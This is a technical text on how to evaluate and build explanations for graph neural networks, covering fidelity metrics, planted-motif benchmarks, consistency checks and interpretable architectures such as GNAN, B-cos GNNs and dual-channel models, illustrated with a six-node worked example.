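Scores in the six-node model always lie between −1 and 1, so we can treat (1 + score)/2 as the probability of class A. For node 1, this probability is 0.61. Deleting the left-hand triangle's edges leaves node 1 with only its own value of −1, and the probability falls to 0. Keeping only those edges raises it to 0.67. For comparison with random edges, the last column of the table gives each fidelity score averaged over all edge sets of the same size.

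| Selected edges | Number | Fid⁺ | Fid⁻ | Combined | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand triangle | 3 | 0.61 | −0.06 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Both triangles | 6 | 0.61 | −0.06 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Whole graph | 7 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Right-hand triangle | 3 | 0 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.25 |

The left-hand triangle is a good explanation by these scores, and the right-hand triangle is a useless one. But the whole graph scores almost as well as the left-hand triangle, although it explains nothing. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, makes the general point that the full input is always a faithful explanation, so size has to count too. Adding the right-hand triangle to the left-hand one doubles the explanation's size without changing either fidelity score. Comparing the result with random edges exposes this padding, because six edges chosen at random from the seven already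 score 0.63.

A low combined score doesn't prove an explanation is wrong. In the redundancy model, the node's own features have a $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ of 0 because the neighbours alone give the same output. Their $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ is also 0 because the features alone give that output too. In the synergy model, both values are 1. The combined score is therefore 0 in both models, even though the features contribute to the prediction, so it's worth reporting the two fidelity scores separately.

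Fidelity scores from different studies are also hard to compare, because they depend on how the researchers removed the inputs. If the explanation of node 1's class is "node 2", the four ways of removing node 2 compared earlier give $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ values from 0.11 to 0.20. The scores also depend on the model's confidence. If we turned scores $s$ into probabilities with the steeper function $1/(1+e^{-10s})$, every predicted class would stay the same, but $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ for the left-hand triangle would rise from 0.61 to 0.90. A more confident network can therefore seem to have better explanations only because its probabilities have further to fall.

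### How far real attributions beat random edges

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, compared eight models on eight node-classification datasets. They explained every model's predictions with the same method, which ranks edges by gradient, or how strongly the output responds to a small change in each edge's weight. For each test node, they masked the top-ranked 10 per cent of edges within two steps of it, computed the combined fidelity score and subtracted the score for the same number of random edges. The combined score runs up to about 100. The average difference was 31.3 points for GFT and 24.3 for GIT, both large models pretrained on several graphs. It was 27.2 for GraphSAGE and at most 14.0 for each of the other five.

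Guo and colleagues conclude that only a small subset of the models consistently beat random edges. But their figures suggest that the models differ in how much they beat random edges, not in whether they do. The GCN's lift was 11.6 points on Cora and 5.4 on CiteSeer, although the CiteSeer figure had a standard deviation of 5.7 over five runs. The weakest results were close to zero. GraphMAE, a pretrained model, gained only 1.2 points on Tolokers, a graph of crowdsourcing workers.

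Since the explanation method was the same throughout, the differences come from the models or from how well gradients suit them. A small lift can mean that the gradients picked the wrong edges. It can also mean that the model relies evenly on many edges, so no tenth of them matters much more than any other and even a perfect ranking would have a small lift. Testing several explanation methods on the same model would help tell these possibilities apart.

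### Planting a known answer

Another approach is to build a dataset in which the correct explanation is known. The most common one is BA-Shapes, which Ying and colleagues used to test GNNExplainer. It starts with a random graph of 300 nodes, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many edges. The designers then attach 80 "houses" to random nodes, each with five nodes and six edges that form a square with a triangular roof, and add a few random edges as noise. The network classifies each node as the top of a house, a shoulder, a bottom corner or not in a house. For a node in a house, the correct explanation is the six edges of that house, and a good explainer should return them.

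Comparing an explanation with a planted answer seems to avoid the problems of removal. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found that the two kinds of test largely agree on three datasets (BA-Shapes, a similar one with planted rings, and a set of molecules). Explainers that did well on necessity and sufficiency also tended to match the planted answer. But the answers in all three datasets are small and compact, so these results are weak grounds for expecting the same agreement where the evidence is spread over a community.

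The planted answer may also not be what the network uses. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) identified several ways this can happen, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) sets them out.

A network trained to tell graphs with a house from graphs with a ring may predict "house" by default whenever it detects no ring. The house then plays no part in the prediction, so even a perfect explainer can't find it. The network may instead need only part of the evidence. If the roof is enough to recognise a house, a faithful explanation will leave out the floor and get a lower score for it.

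A trivial rule can also match the planted answer. When the answer always lies close to the target, a rule that returns the target's nearest neighbours may score well without using the neural network. If an explainer scores no better than this rule, its explanations may reflect nothing about the network either.

The remaining pitfalls come from the network itself. A badly trained network may base its predictions on something other than the house, in which case the explainer scores poorly because of the network's failure. Some architectures also can't use the planted clue in isolation. The six-node model always mixes node 4's −1 into node 1's score, so a faithful explanation has to include node 4 even if the true label depends only on the triangle.

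Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer still prefer planted answers to removal tests. They object that removal makes redundant evidence look irrelevant, as it does in the redundancy model. So they built three new benchmarks to avoid the traps. The two graph-specific explainers they tried, GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer, did badly. Gradient-based methods had mixed results, and no method did well on all three benchmarks.

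### What a house benchmark measures in practice

In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) checked whether a GCN trained on BA-Shapes needs the whole house motif to classify a node correctly. They gave the network different parts of the graph and recorded its prediction and the entropy of its output, which is lower when the prediction is more confident. For left shoulder nodes, the triangle alone and the square alone each produced the right class, with entropy about as low as for the whole house. For shoulder nodes in general, the entropy was 0.96 with the house and 0.93 with the entire receptive field, so the house didn't give the most confident prediction.

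An explainer that returned the triangle and three unrelated edges would find half of the planted house's edges. When limited to six edges, GNNExplainer found an average of 51 per cent of the house's edges for shoulder nodes. That average doesn't show whether GNNExplainer missed edges the network used or correctly left out edges the network didn't need.

Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest trying several candidate shapes on the trained network and taking the best one as the correct answer. The answer then depends on the particular network, as it should, but it comes from a removal test and so has that test's problems.

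They also criticise the usual measure of success, the AUC, because it can be high even when an explainer selects the wrong edges. Suppose 1,000 edges surround a node, six of them belong to the house, and an explainer ranks 20 wrong edges above all six. None of its top six edges is right, but its AUC is still 974/994, or 0.98, because it ranks the house edges above the other 974. A measure based on precision, the share of selected edges that are correct, leaves out the many wrong edges that are easy to rule out. For shoulder nodes, GNNExplainer's AUC was 0.98, but its score on the precision-based measure was 0.51.

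How much of the motif GNNExplainer finds also depends on the size limit, which Ying and colleagues set to the motif's true size. When the limit was raised from six edges to 20, GNNExplainer found 82 per cent of the house for shoulder nodes, up from 51 per cent, and 98 per cent for top nodes, up from 65 per cent.

Himmelhuber and colleagues fed the trimmed explanations back into the network, a check that takes one extra run. The predicted class changed for 19 per cent of the explanations from GNNExplainer, 18 per cent from PGExplainer and 39 per cent from CF-GNNExplainer. The 39 per cent figure is weaker evidence against CF-GNNExplainer, because that method searches for edges whose removal changes the prediction, not edges that are sufficient on their own. GNNExplainer does search for a sufficient subgraph, so a changed class means its explanation has failed.

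### GraphXAI

*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) describes GraphXAI, a software library that tries to avoid these traps with a new generator of test graphs. The generator makes many small subgraphs, each grown around a motif such as a house, and links them together. A node is near a house if at least one of its neighbours belongs to that house, and the node's label is the number of houses nearby minus one. Every node is near at least one house, so no class is defined by the absence of houses. The generator also adds nodes to each house that aren't part of the correct explanation, so returning everything nearby isn't enough. Where several explanations are equally valid, as in a molecule with two benzene rings, the library compares the explanation being tested with the valid one it matches best.

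Even with this design, a network choosing between two classes can predict "one house" by default unless it detects signs of a second. The standard version also gives each node 11 features, four of them correlated with the label, so a network could rely partly on those four and less on the houses.

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explainers on a standard graph of more than 10,000 nodes and had each one select the top quarter of the nodes around the target. They measured three things:

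- Overlap is the number of nodes in both the explanation and the planted answer, divided by the number in either.
- Unfaithfulness measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the network sees only the selected nodes' features.
- Instability measures how much the explanation changes after tiny changes to the input that leave the network's behaviour almost the same.

| Explainer | Overlap (higher is better) | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
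|---|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 0.148 | 0.579 | 0.920 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 | 0.745 |
| GradCAM | 0.222 | 0.452 | 0.263 |
| Gradient | 0.193 | 0.392 | 0.806 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.217 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.142 | 0.545 | 0.727 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.133 | 0.541 | 0.984 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 | 0.431 |

Three of the explainers overlapped less with the planted answer than random nodes did. The best one, SubgraphX, had an overlap of only about a third, and its explanations changed a lot after tiny changes to the input. PGExplainer was the most stable but hardly more faithful than random. A rule that always returned the same nodes would be perfectly stable, so stability is useful evidence only if the explanation also passes another test. Explanations of node features did even worse, with the most faithful method beating random features by just 0.001.

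Other comparisons rank explainers differently. Chaszczewicz lists several that disagree about whether SubgraphX or simple gradients work best, and notes that the ranking can change with the dataset and the architecture. *GraphFramEx* found that simple rules such as PageRank, which scores nodes by how often a random walk visits them, almost always beat the more elaborate explainers on the older synthetic graphs. It also offers a decision tree for choosing an explainer, but in the paper's own test on a new dataset, the best method was not in the tree. A good benchmark result is therefore a reason to try an explainer, but it still needs to be checked on the network in question.

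*GInX-Eval* adds two reference points to the random comparison, the planted answer and an inverted ranking that gives the planted edges the lowest importance. A sensible test should score the planted answer above random edges and the inverted ranking below them. If it doesn't, the test or the planted answer may be wrong, and the scores of real explainers mean little.

### Running the explainer again

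Another check, which needs no planted answer, is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones, run the explainer again and see whether the explanation changes. Chaszczewicz describes an experiment that ran this check on image classifiers and also tested networks trained on random labels. Only two of the explanation methods fully passed, while the rest produced much the same picture whether or not the network had learnt anything.

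A failed randomisation test is harder to interpret for GNNs. In a GCN without nonlinearities, influence shares depend only on the graph, as shown earlier, so randomising the weights would leave a correct map of them unchanged. That map would describe the architecture rather than anything the network learnt from data. Chaszczewicz mentions a similar reply in the debate over images, that a failed test may reflect the combination of network and task rather than a general flaw in the method.

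Another check is to apply an explainer to its own output. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, using four networks that select an explanation as part of making each prediction. Each network gives every edge an importance score between 0 and 1, weakens the edges accordingly and classifies the resulting graph. The researchers fed the weakened graph back into the same network and compared the new scores with the old ones. All four networks were inconsistent, scoring some edges differently the second time. On graphs built with a known correct explanation, the scores changed mainly on edges outside that explanation, while the edges inside it mostly kept theirs.

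They trace the changes to message passing. Weakening some edges alters the representations of the nodes they touch, and the network uses those representations to score the other edges. We can see the same effect in the six-node graph by scoring each edge by how far node 1's score falls when we delete it:

| Edge | Importance in the full graph | Importance in the left-hand triangle alone |
|---|---|---|
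| 1–2 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 1–3 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 2–3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3–4 | −0.11 | absent |

An explainer that kept the edges with positive scores would return the triangle both times, but the importance of edge 1–3 nearly triples. In the full graph, this edge also carries node 4's −1, which lowers its importance. Both columns are correct for the graph they describe. The importance of an edge depends on what else is present, so inconsistency alone doesn't prove that an explanation is false.

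Tai and colleagues propose that a network gives some edges a stable high or low score because of the nodes they join, and scores the rest mainly by their surroundings. Pressure to keep explanations short affects which edges are in each group. On a synthetic dataset, the planted edges' scores stayed stable under moderate pressure, and accuracy was about 95 to 97 per cent. Under the strongest pressure, even the planted edges' scores varied with their surroundings, and accuracy dropped to 81 per cent.

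They use this to clean up explanations. If an edge scores $m^{(1)}$ on the first pass and $m^{(2)}$ on the second, its new score is

$$\tilde m=\max\left(0,\;\left(1-\eta\,|m^{(1)}-m^{(2)}|\right)m^{(1)}\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta=1$, an edge that falls from 0.8 to 0.3 gets a new score of 0.4, and an edge that stays at 0.6 keeps its 0.6 and overtakes it. The correction improved agreement with the known answers in all 16 combinations of four networks and four datasets, by up to 3.9 points of AUC, for about 4 to 6 per cent more computation. Its effect on fidelity was mixed. All of these tests concern the classification of whole graphs, so the method's value for a single node's prediction is unknown. And an edge that the network wrongly but consistently scores highly will pass.

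### Judging explanations by whether they generalise

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, start from the idea that the true cause of a label should keep predicting it on unfamiliar graphs. A molecule's mutagenic group, for instance, should matter in heavy molecules as well as light ones. They therefore train a new network with a penalty for responding to nodes outside the explanation, test it on graphs unlike those in training and compare it with a network trained normally:

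$$\mathrm{EGS}=\frac{\text{performance with the explanation}-\text{performance without}}{\text{performance without}}\times 100\%$$

They divided each dataset into quarters by some property, such as molecular weight, then trained on one quarter and tested on the others. They trained 11,200 models in total on two synthetic and two molecular datasets, covering four architectures and eight explainers. When the explanations were the known correct answers and the model was a graph attention network, the main results showed gains of 0.01 to 10.58 per cent across all datasets and splits. Most explainers also helped on the mutagenicity data, but much less than the known answers did.

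These gains probably look larger than they are. For each training quarter, Zhang and colleagues report only the best result from three test quarters, and the best of three noisy results will tend to be positive even if the explanation makes no difference. This affects comparisons between explainers less, since each gets the same advantage.

The score also depends on the procedure that combines many explanations into a single pattern. On the dataset with planted triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to their own procedure, which often reduced the explanations to a path of three nodes. Such a path occurs almost everywhere, so the procedure marked every node as important. The penalty therefore applied to nothing, and the new network was the same as the ordinary one.

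Even a perfect version of this test would check whether an explanation matches the data rather than the model. If a network recognises mutagenic molecules by a shortcut that fails on heavier molecules, an explanation that reports the shortcut is faithful to the model but should get a low score on the test.

### Different graphs with the same representation

Metamers of a model are different inputs that produce the same internal representation in it. The term comes from colours that differ physically but look identical to the eye. Metamers limit how specific an explanation can be, and in a GNN they can be graphs that are very different from each other.

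One graph consists of two separate triangles, each with the node features −1, 1 and 1. Another is a ring of six nodes with the features −1, 1, 1, −1, 1 and 1 in order. In both graphs, every node with −1 has two neighbours with 1, and every node with 1 has one neighbour of each kind. Message passing updates each node using only its own representation and those of its neighbours, so after any number of layers, all the nodes that started with −1 have the same representation across both graphs, as do all the nodes that started with 1. This holds for every network of the general form given at the start, whatever its weights. The averaging model, for example, gives all 12 nodes a score of 1/3.

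The triangles are two perfect communities, whereas the ring has no such groups. The network would produce exactly the same output on both graphs, so belonging to a tightly knit group can't be why it puts the node in class A, even if that might sound right for the triangles. The accurate explanation is that the node has two neighbours with a 1, and each of those has another neighbour with a 1, which is true in both graphs.

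This also qualifies the earlier finding that node 1's class depends on its closed triangle. Deleting the edge 2–3 changes the score only because nodes 2 and 3 each lose a neighbour with a 1. The score would be the same if nodes 2 and 3 were linked to two other nodes with the same features and surroundings instead of to each other.

Similarly, if nodes 1 and 3 swap features in the six-node graph, node 1's score is still 8/36, because both nodes have a weight of 11/36. But node 1's own feature now supports class A, and node 3's counts against it. The correct attributions for the original and swapped inputs can therefore be quite different, even though node 1's final representation is the same. A reader couldn't tell from that representation alone which of the two graphs the network had received.

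Metamers can therefore test the wording of an explanation. If a change to the graph makes the description no longer apply but leaves the representation the same, the description is too specific. Failing to find such a change is weaker evidence that the description is not too specific, because the search may have missed one.

### What to report with an explanation

A reader can't judge an explanation from a picture of highlighted edges alone. The table shows the details that should accompany the picture, filled in for node 1.

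| Detail | Report for node 1 |
|---|---|
| Selection and size | edges 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3, three of the graph's seven |
| Removal | delete edges and recompute the averages |
| Baseline | none needed, because all features keep their values |
| Fidelity | Fid⁺ 0.61, Fid⁻ −0.06 |
| Random comparison | 0.77 combined, against 0.25 for random sets of three edges |
| Repeated runs | identical, because the search tries all 35 sets of three edges |

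Larger graphs have too many sets of edges to try them all, so one has to sample perhaps 100 random sets of the same size and report the spread as well as the average. The random edges should come from the target's receptive field. Otherwise most of them can't affect the prediction, and almost any explanation will beat them.

One way to check an explainer that starts from random values, such as GNNExplainer, is to run it ten times on the unchanged network and report how much the selected edges overlap. Fidelity scores help interpret low overlap. If the selections differ and most fail the sufficiency test, the search is unreliable. If they differ and all pass, the network probably has many interchangeable pieces of evidence, as in the 50-node community. The accurate explanation is then the whole group, with one selection shown as an example.

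## Building a model whose contributions can be read off

An ordinary GNN needs all these checks because nothing in its design shows how it uses its inputs. The alternative is to restrict the network before training so that it calculates each input's contribution as part of making a prediction. This can reduce accuracy, and each design makes only some parts of the calculation readable.

### One curve per feature and one for distance

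Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, drop message passing altogether. Their graph neural additive network (GNAN) learns one curve $f_k$ per feature, which turns the feature's value into a contribution, and one curve $\rho$ that sets how much nodes at each distance count. The score of node $i$ is

$$s_i=\sum_j\frac{1}{n_i(d_{ij})}\;\rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right)\sum_k f_k(x_{jk})$$

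Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $n_i(d)$ is the number of nodes at distance $d$ from node $i$. Because of the division by $n_i$, $\rho$ sets the total weight of all nodes at a given distance. A small neural network computes each curve from a single input number, so one can plot it. Every term in the sum belongs to one feature of one node, and the terms with $d=0$ come from the target's own features.

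For the mutagenicity data, the whole trained model fits into one figure, with a value for each of 14 atom types, a distance curve and a constant of −5.67. Calcium, sodium and lithium raise the score, while nitrogen and phosphorus lower it slightly. A chemist can compare these values with what is already known. The value for nitrogen also shows a drawback of the restriction. Nitro groups, which contain nitrogen, are a well-known cause of mutations, but GNAN has no term for a combination of atoms, so a nitrogen atom's contribution can't depend on which elements surround it.

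GNAN can come close to the six-node averaging model. With $f(x)=x$ and $\rho$ equal to 11/36, 22/36, 3/36 and 0 for distances 0 to 3, node 1's score is again 8/36, and all six nodes keep their classes. But node 3's score is 0.02 instead of 0.04, because nodes 1, 2 and 4 are all one step from node 3 and GNAN has to give them equal weight. The averaging model gave nodes 1 and 2, which are in node 3's own triangle, nearly twice the weight of node 4. The difference is larger when we delete the edge 2–3. Node 1's score dropped to 0 in the averaging model, but it stays at 8/36 in GNAN because no distance from node 1 has changed.

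GNAN therefore separates a node's own features from those of other nodes, but it has no term for a community. A community affects the score only through the short distances between its members, and the curve for distance 1 is the same whether a node's neighbours are tightly connected to each other or have no edges between them.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues compared GNAN with six other GNNs on 13 tasks, and it came first or second on nine. It had the lowest error on three tasks that involved predicting molecular properties which depend on distant atoms. Its clearest loss was on NCI1, a set of 4,110 compounds tested against lung cancer, where its accuracy was 76.9 per cent and the best ordinary network's was 80.5. On Cora, its accuracy was 81.1 per cent and the best network's was 83.1.

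### A linear map that changes with the input

Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, keep message passing but replace the nonlinear parts of the network. For an input $x$ and a list of weights $\hat w$ of length 1, a B-cos unit computes

$$f(x)=|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w\cdot x$$

The cosine is 1 if the input points in the same direction as the weights and 0 if it is at right angles to them. With $B=1$, the unit is linear. With a larger $B$, it responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights. This encourages the network to learn weights that look like the patterns it detects.

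For a given input, the cosine is a number, so the unit multiplies that input by fixed weights. If the network combines nodes only by summing, the same holds for the whole network. Its output is $W(X,A)\,x$, where $x$ lists every feature of every node and the matrix $W$ depends on the input. Multiplying each feature by its entry in $W$ gives contributions that add up exactly to the score. Computing them takes one forward and one backward pass.

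An input's exact contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a unit with $B=2$ gives equal weights of 0.71 to two inputs, and both inputs are 1. The output is 1.41, and each input contributes 0.71. If we set one input to 0, the output falls by 0.91 to 0.5, because the input vector no longer points in the same direction as the weights. The contributions are correct only for the input the network received, because the matrix used to calculate them changes with the input.

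Groß and colleagues built a B-cos version of the graph isomorphism network (GIN) and compared its F1 with that of an ordinary GIN. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of true cases found. The B-cos network scored lower on NCI1 (0.72 against 0.80) and on a set of molecules tested against HIV (0.73 against 0.79). Both networks scored 0.69 on PATTERN, a node-classification task on graphs with planted groups. On handwritten digits turned into graphs of image patches, the B-cos network scored 0.93. They report 0.86 for the ordinary GIN in one comparison and about 0.90 in another, so the size of the B-cos network's lead is uncertain.

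The contributions matched planted explanations well. On graphs containing a house or a ring, the top-ranked nodes had an overlap of 0.84 with the planted motif, compared with 0.57 for GNNExplainer on the ordinary GIN. Each explanation took 0.6 milliseconds, while GNNExplainer took 291. This overlap measures whether the explanations are plausible, as Groß and colleagues point out, while their faithfulness comes from how the model is built.

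In one of the test sets, the molecules have a benzene ring with two halogen atoms, and the nine classes combine the element (chlorine, fluorine or bromine) with the relative position of the two atoms on the ring. The node features alone reveal the element, and the edges alone reveal the position. The B-cos network classified every molecule correctly and identified the right eight atoms almost perfectly. But it divides the whole score among atom features, so its contributions don't show how much came from the element and how much from the position. Edges affect the score through $W$ but receive no contribution of their own, and neither do bond features.

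### Exact attribution along a path

A well-known attribution method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. At each point on the way, it measures how strongly the score $f$ responds to each feature:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\tau(x-x')\big)\,d\tau$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. For an ordinary GNN, one has to approximate the integral, typically with dozens of points along the path, so the sum is slightly inaccurate.

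In *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) remove this error by changing the network. Their framework, APEX, uses a version of GIN called PolyGIN, whose only nonlinear step is $z+\theta z^2$ with a learned $\theta$. Each such step at most doubles the degree of the polynomial, so after $L$ steps the score is a polynomial of degree at most $2^L$ in the features, and its derivative has degree at most $2^L-1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for numerical integration, integrates a polynomial of that degree exactly with $2^{L-1}$ points, so the four-step network in their tests needs eight.

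Even an exact integral doesn't distinguish redundancy from synergy. With a baseline of 0, it assigns 1/2 to each input in both of the earlier invented models, the same as the input's Shapley value.

The baseline matters more than the numerical error. The six-node model is linear, so its path attributions are exact for any baseline. With a baseline of 0 for every node, node 1's own feature gets −0.31 and its two neighbours get 0.31 each. With a baseline of −1, node 1's feature gets 0 and the neighbours get 0.61 each. Both sets of attributions add up perfectly, but node 1's feature counts against class A in the first and plays no part in the second. Feng and colleagues used a baseline of zero features in their tests.

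B-cos networks also make this choice, implicitly fixing the baseline at zero. They have no constant terms, so a feature of 0 always contributes 0. In the digit graphs, a black patch has brightness 0, so its brightness cannot contribute to the prediction. Groß and colleagues therefore gave every patch a second feature, equal to 1 minus the brightness.

PolyGIN's accuracy was within one percentage point of GIN's on all five datasets and slightly higher on one. It sometimes needed much longer training, such as 800 passes through the mutagenicity data instead of 100. The ordinary GIN in this comparison reached 81.8 per cent on that data, while the one that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues compared with GNAN reached only 69.4. The training and test procedures differed, but the gap suggests that GNAN's 72.2 per cent looked competitive partly because the models it was compared with were weak.

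The guarantee covers raw class scores but not the probabilities computed from them, because the function that converts scores to probabilities isn't a polynomial. The edges stay fixed along the path, so they again receive no credit. Feng and colleagues also note that even when the integral is exact, the explanation may not agree with what people know about the task.

### A weight between own features and the graph

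The Tikhonov layer of Tremblay and colleagues comes closest to reporting the balance between features and structure directly. It replaces each node's feature $x_i$ with a value $z_i$, choosing all the values together to minimise

$$\sum_i q_i(x_i-z_i)^2+z^\top p(L)\,z$$

The first term penalises moving away from a node's own feature, with a weight $q_i$ for each node. The second penalises patterns that don't fit the graph. $L$ is the normalised Laplacian, a matrix that measures how much values differ across edges, and $p$ is a learned polynomial. The layer pulls linked nodes together if $p$ is increasing and allows them to differ if $p$ is decreasing.

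In the six-node graph, let $p(L)=L/2$ and hold every node except node 1 at its own feature. With $q_1=10$, node 1's value is −0.91, close to its feature of −1. With $q_1=0.1$, the value is 0.59, because the feature has little weight and the neighbours mostly determine the value. A small $q$ therefore shows that the value depends mainly on the graph, but it doesn't separate the neighbours' features from the community, because the 0.59 comes from the features of nodes 2 and 3. If we also delete the edge 2–3 and keep the same weights, the value rises to 0.84 even though the triangle is gone.

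Tremblay and colleagues tested the weights on graphs from the contextual stochastic block model. The network had to distinguish graphs with two communities and matching features from rewired graphs with neither. The median $q$ was large when most of the signal was in the features and became small as the signal moved into the graph. In this controlled setting, the weights tracked which source was informative, without any instruction about which one to use.

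Other tests are harder to interpret. In one, the network had to detect whether a graph contained a triangle, and every node had the same feature. The triangle's nodes got larger weights than the rest. A large $q$ should mean that a node's own feature drives the prediction, but identical features can't reveal a triangle. The information must have come through the weights, which a separate GNN of any depth computes from the whole graph. Tremblay and colleagues prove that different weights always produce a different layer, so the weights accurately describe what the layer does. They acknowledge that the GNN computing the weights may still learn shortcuts. They also found that repeated training on the same task could produce different explanations, some hard to understand.

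The model was highly accurate on these tests, but most of them were synthetic. When it predicted a graph's diameter, the length of the longest shortest path between any two nodes, its average error was 1.20 steps, compared with about 1.6 for the best deep GNN and 1.05 for the best transformer.

### Models that select their own subgraph

In a different family, self-explaining GNNs, an extractor picks a subgraph and a classifier makes the prediction from it. The subgraph is the explanation, and it seems faithful by design because the classifier receives no other input.

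Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues tested this in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023). They used one model of this kind and three that compare the input with learned examples, called prototypes, and then mark the matching part of the graph. On two sets of molecules and two synthetic datasets, they compared each explanation with a random subgraph of the same size, using three measures of faithfulness. The random subgraph did at least as well in 15 of 42 comparisons, excluding two cases where a model had failed to learn the task, though many differences were within the spread between runs. One prototype model classified every house-or-ring graph correctly, yet removing its explanations changed almost none of its predictions, while removing random subgraphs changed half. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that such a model is faithful to its prototypes, but that translating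 prototypes into nodes and edges loses this faithfulness.

A model with an extractor can fail more seriously, because the extractor sees the whole graph. It could determine the class from any information in the graph, then pass on a subgraph that only encodes the answer. In the six-node graph, it might select the edge 1–2 for class A and the edge 5–6 for class B. The classifier could tell these edges apart by their features and would always be right, but the selected edge would not show how the extractor determined the class.

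*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that many self-explaining GNNs can reach the best possible value of their training objective while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer labels. Such explanations can arise in normal training, and an attacker can also plant them to hide the use of a sensitive attribute. Most existing faithfulness measures can miss them, so the paper proposes one that marks them as unfaithful in both cases. An auditor checking whether a network uses a person's ethnicity, for example, therefore can't rely on the subgraph the network gives as its explanation.

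### Sending feature rules and motifs to separate parts

Even a faithful extractor may be trained on the wrong objective. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, common training objectives reward the smallest subgraph that produces the right class by itself. For example, a model might classify a graph by the rule "it has at least one edge" or the rule "every node has at least one edge". The six-node graph satisfies both, and any single edge is a smallest sufficient subgraph for both, so the explanation can't distinguish the rules. Under the first rule, the edge isn't necessary either, since removing it leaves six others.

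This problem is smaller if the label depends on the presence of a motif, because the smallest sufficient subgraph is then the motif, and adding back any other part of the graph can't change the class. Azzolin and colleagues therefore want the extractor to handle only motifs. Their dual-channel GNN adds a linear classifier whose only input is the sum of the node features over the whole graph. A small network combines the two outputs and shows how much it relies on each.

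In one synthetic task, a graph is positive if it contains a cycle and at least two red nodes. The dual-channel model used both parts and classified every test graph correctly, while SMGNN, a self-explaining GNN, reached 95 per cent on its own. In the version built on SMGNN, switching off either part reduced accuracy to about chance. The linear part of that version had learned a threshold of 1.23 red nodes, in effect at least two. In two other tasks, one about which colour was more common and the other about motifs, the model relied only on the appropriate part.

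To measure faithfulness, Azzolin and colleagues divided the score of randomly shuffled explanations by the score of the real ones, so lower is better.

| Base model | Task | Alone | With the linear part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN | cycle and red nodes | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| GSAT | cycle and red nodes | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| SMGNN | motif only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GSAT | motif only | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Only the first improvement is clear. The 0.39 for GSAT, another self-explaining model, has a standard deviation of 0.43. On the motif task, the linear part has nothing to contribute, and SMGNN's explanations were no more faithful than shuffled ones, with or without the linear part.

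The design revealed more on a real dataset of compounds labelled by activity against HIV. When Azzolin and colleagues let the linear part count atoms and pushed it to use few features, the dual-channel models reached an F1 of 0.99, mostly by checking whether a molecule had more than about 13 atoms, a rule that a highlighted subgraph could not have expressed. On five real datasets, adding the linear part raised or lowered performance by at most two points.

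### When a readable model is worth its cost

The designs differ in which of the three sources they separate.

| Design | Separates own features from other nodes' | Has a term for the community |
|---|---|---|
| GNAN | yes, as the term for distance 0 | no, only a weight for each distance |
| B-cos GNN | yes, for each node and feature | no |
| APEX | yes, relative to a baseline | no |
| Tikhonov layer | as a balance at each node, not a sum | no, a small $q$ covers everything around the node |
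| Dual-channel GNN | no, it adds up features over the whole graph | only if the selected subgraph is the community |

GNAN has no separate curve for communities, but it would learn one if communities were detected first and each node's community were given to the model as an extra feature. Under homophily, though, the trained model could rely on either that curve or the neighbours' features, so the curve would show how this model uses communities rather than how important they are in the data.

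The designers defend the loss of accuracy mainly by arguing that explanations of finished models come without guarantees. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues argue that in criminal justice, healthcare and finance, people may reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate model that they can check in full. If a curve contradicts established knowledge, they can correct the model before anyone uses it. They also argue that many real graph problems are simpler than expected, so a restricted model often loses no accuracy. Groß and colleagues also argue for accepting a modest loss, but warn that good explanations can create a false sense of security when the predictions aren't accurate enough.

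The loss of accuracy varies so much between datasets that one has to measure it by training and properly tuning both kinds of model on the data in question. On NCI1, GNAN's loss is about four more errors per hundred compounds. That may be acceptable if a laboratory will test the promising compounds anyway and the chemists want ideas about what to try next. It is harder to justify if people act on the predictions directly and nobody needs the reasons. The readable model also explains only its own predictions, so it has to replace the ordinary GNN and cannot be used to explain it.

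The case for a readable model is strongest where little performance is lost and the split between contributions answers the question people will ask. In Tolokers, for example, the goal is to predict which crowdsourcing workers have been banned, and edges join workers who did the same task. GNAN scored 84.5, slightly above the best ordinary network's 83.8. A worker flagged by the model could learn exactly how much of their score came from their own record and how much came from the records of workers who did the same tasks.
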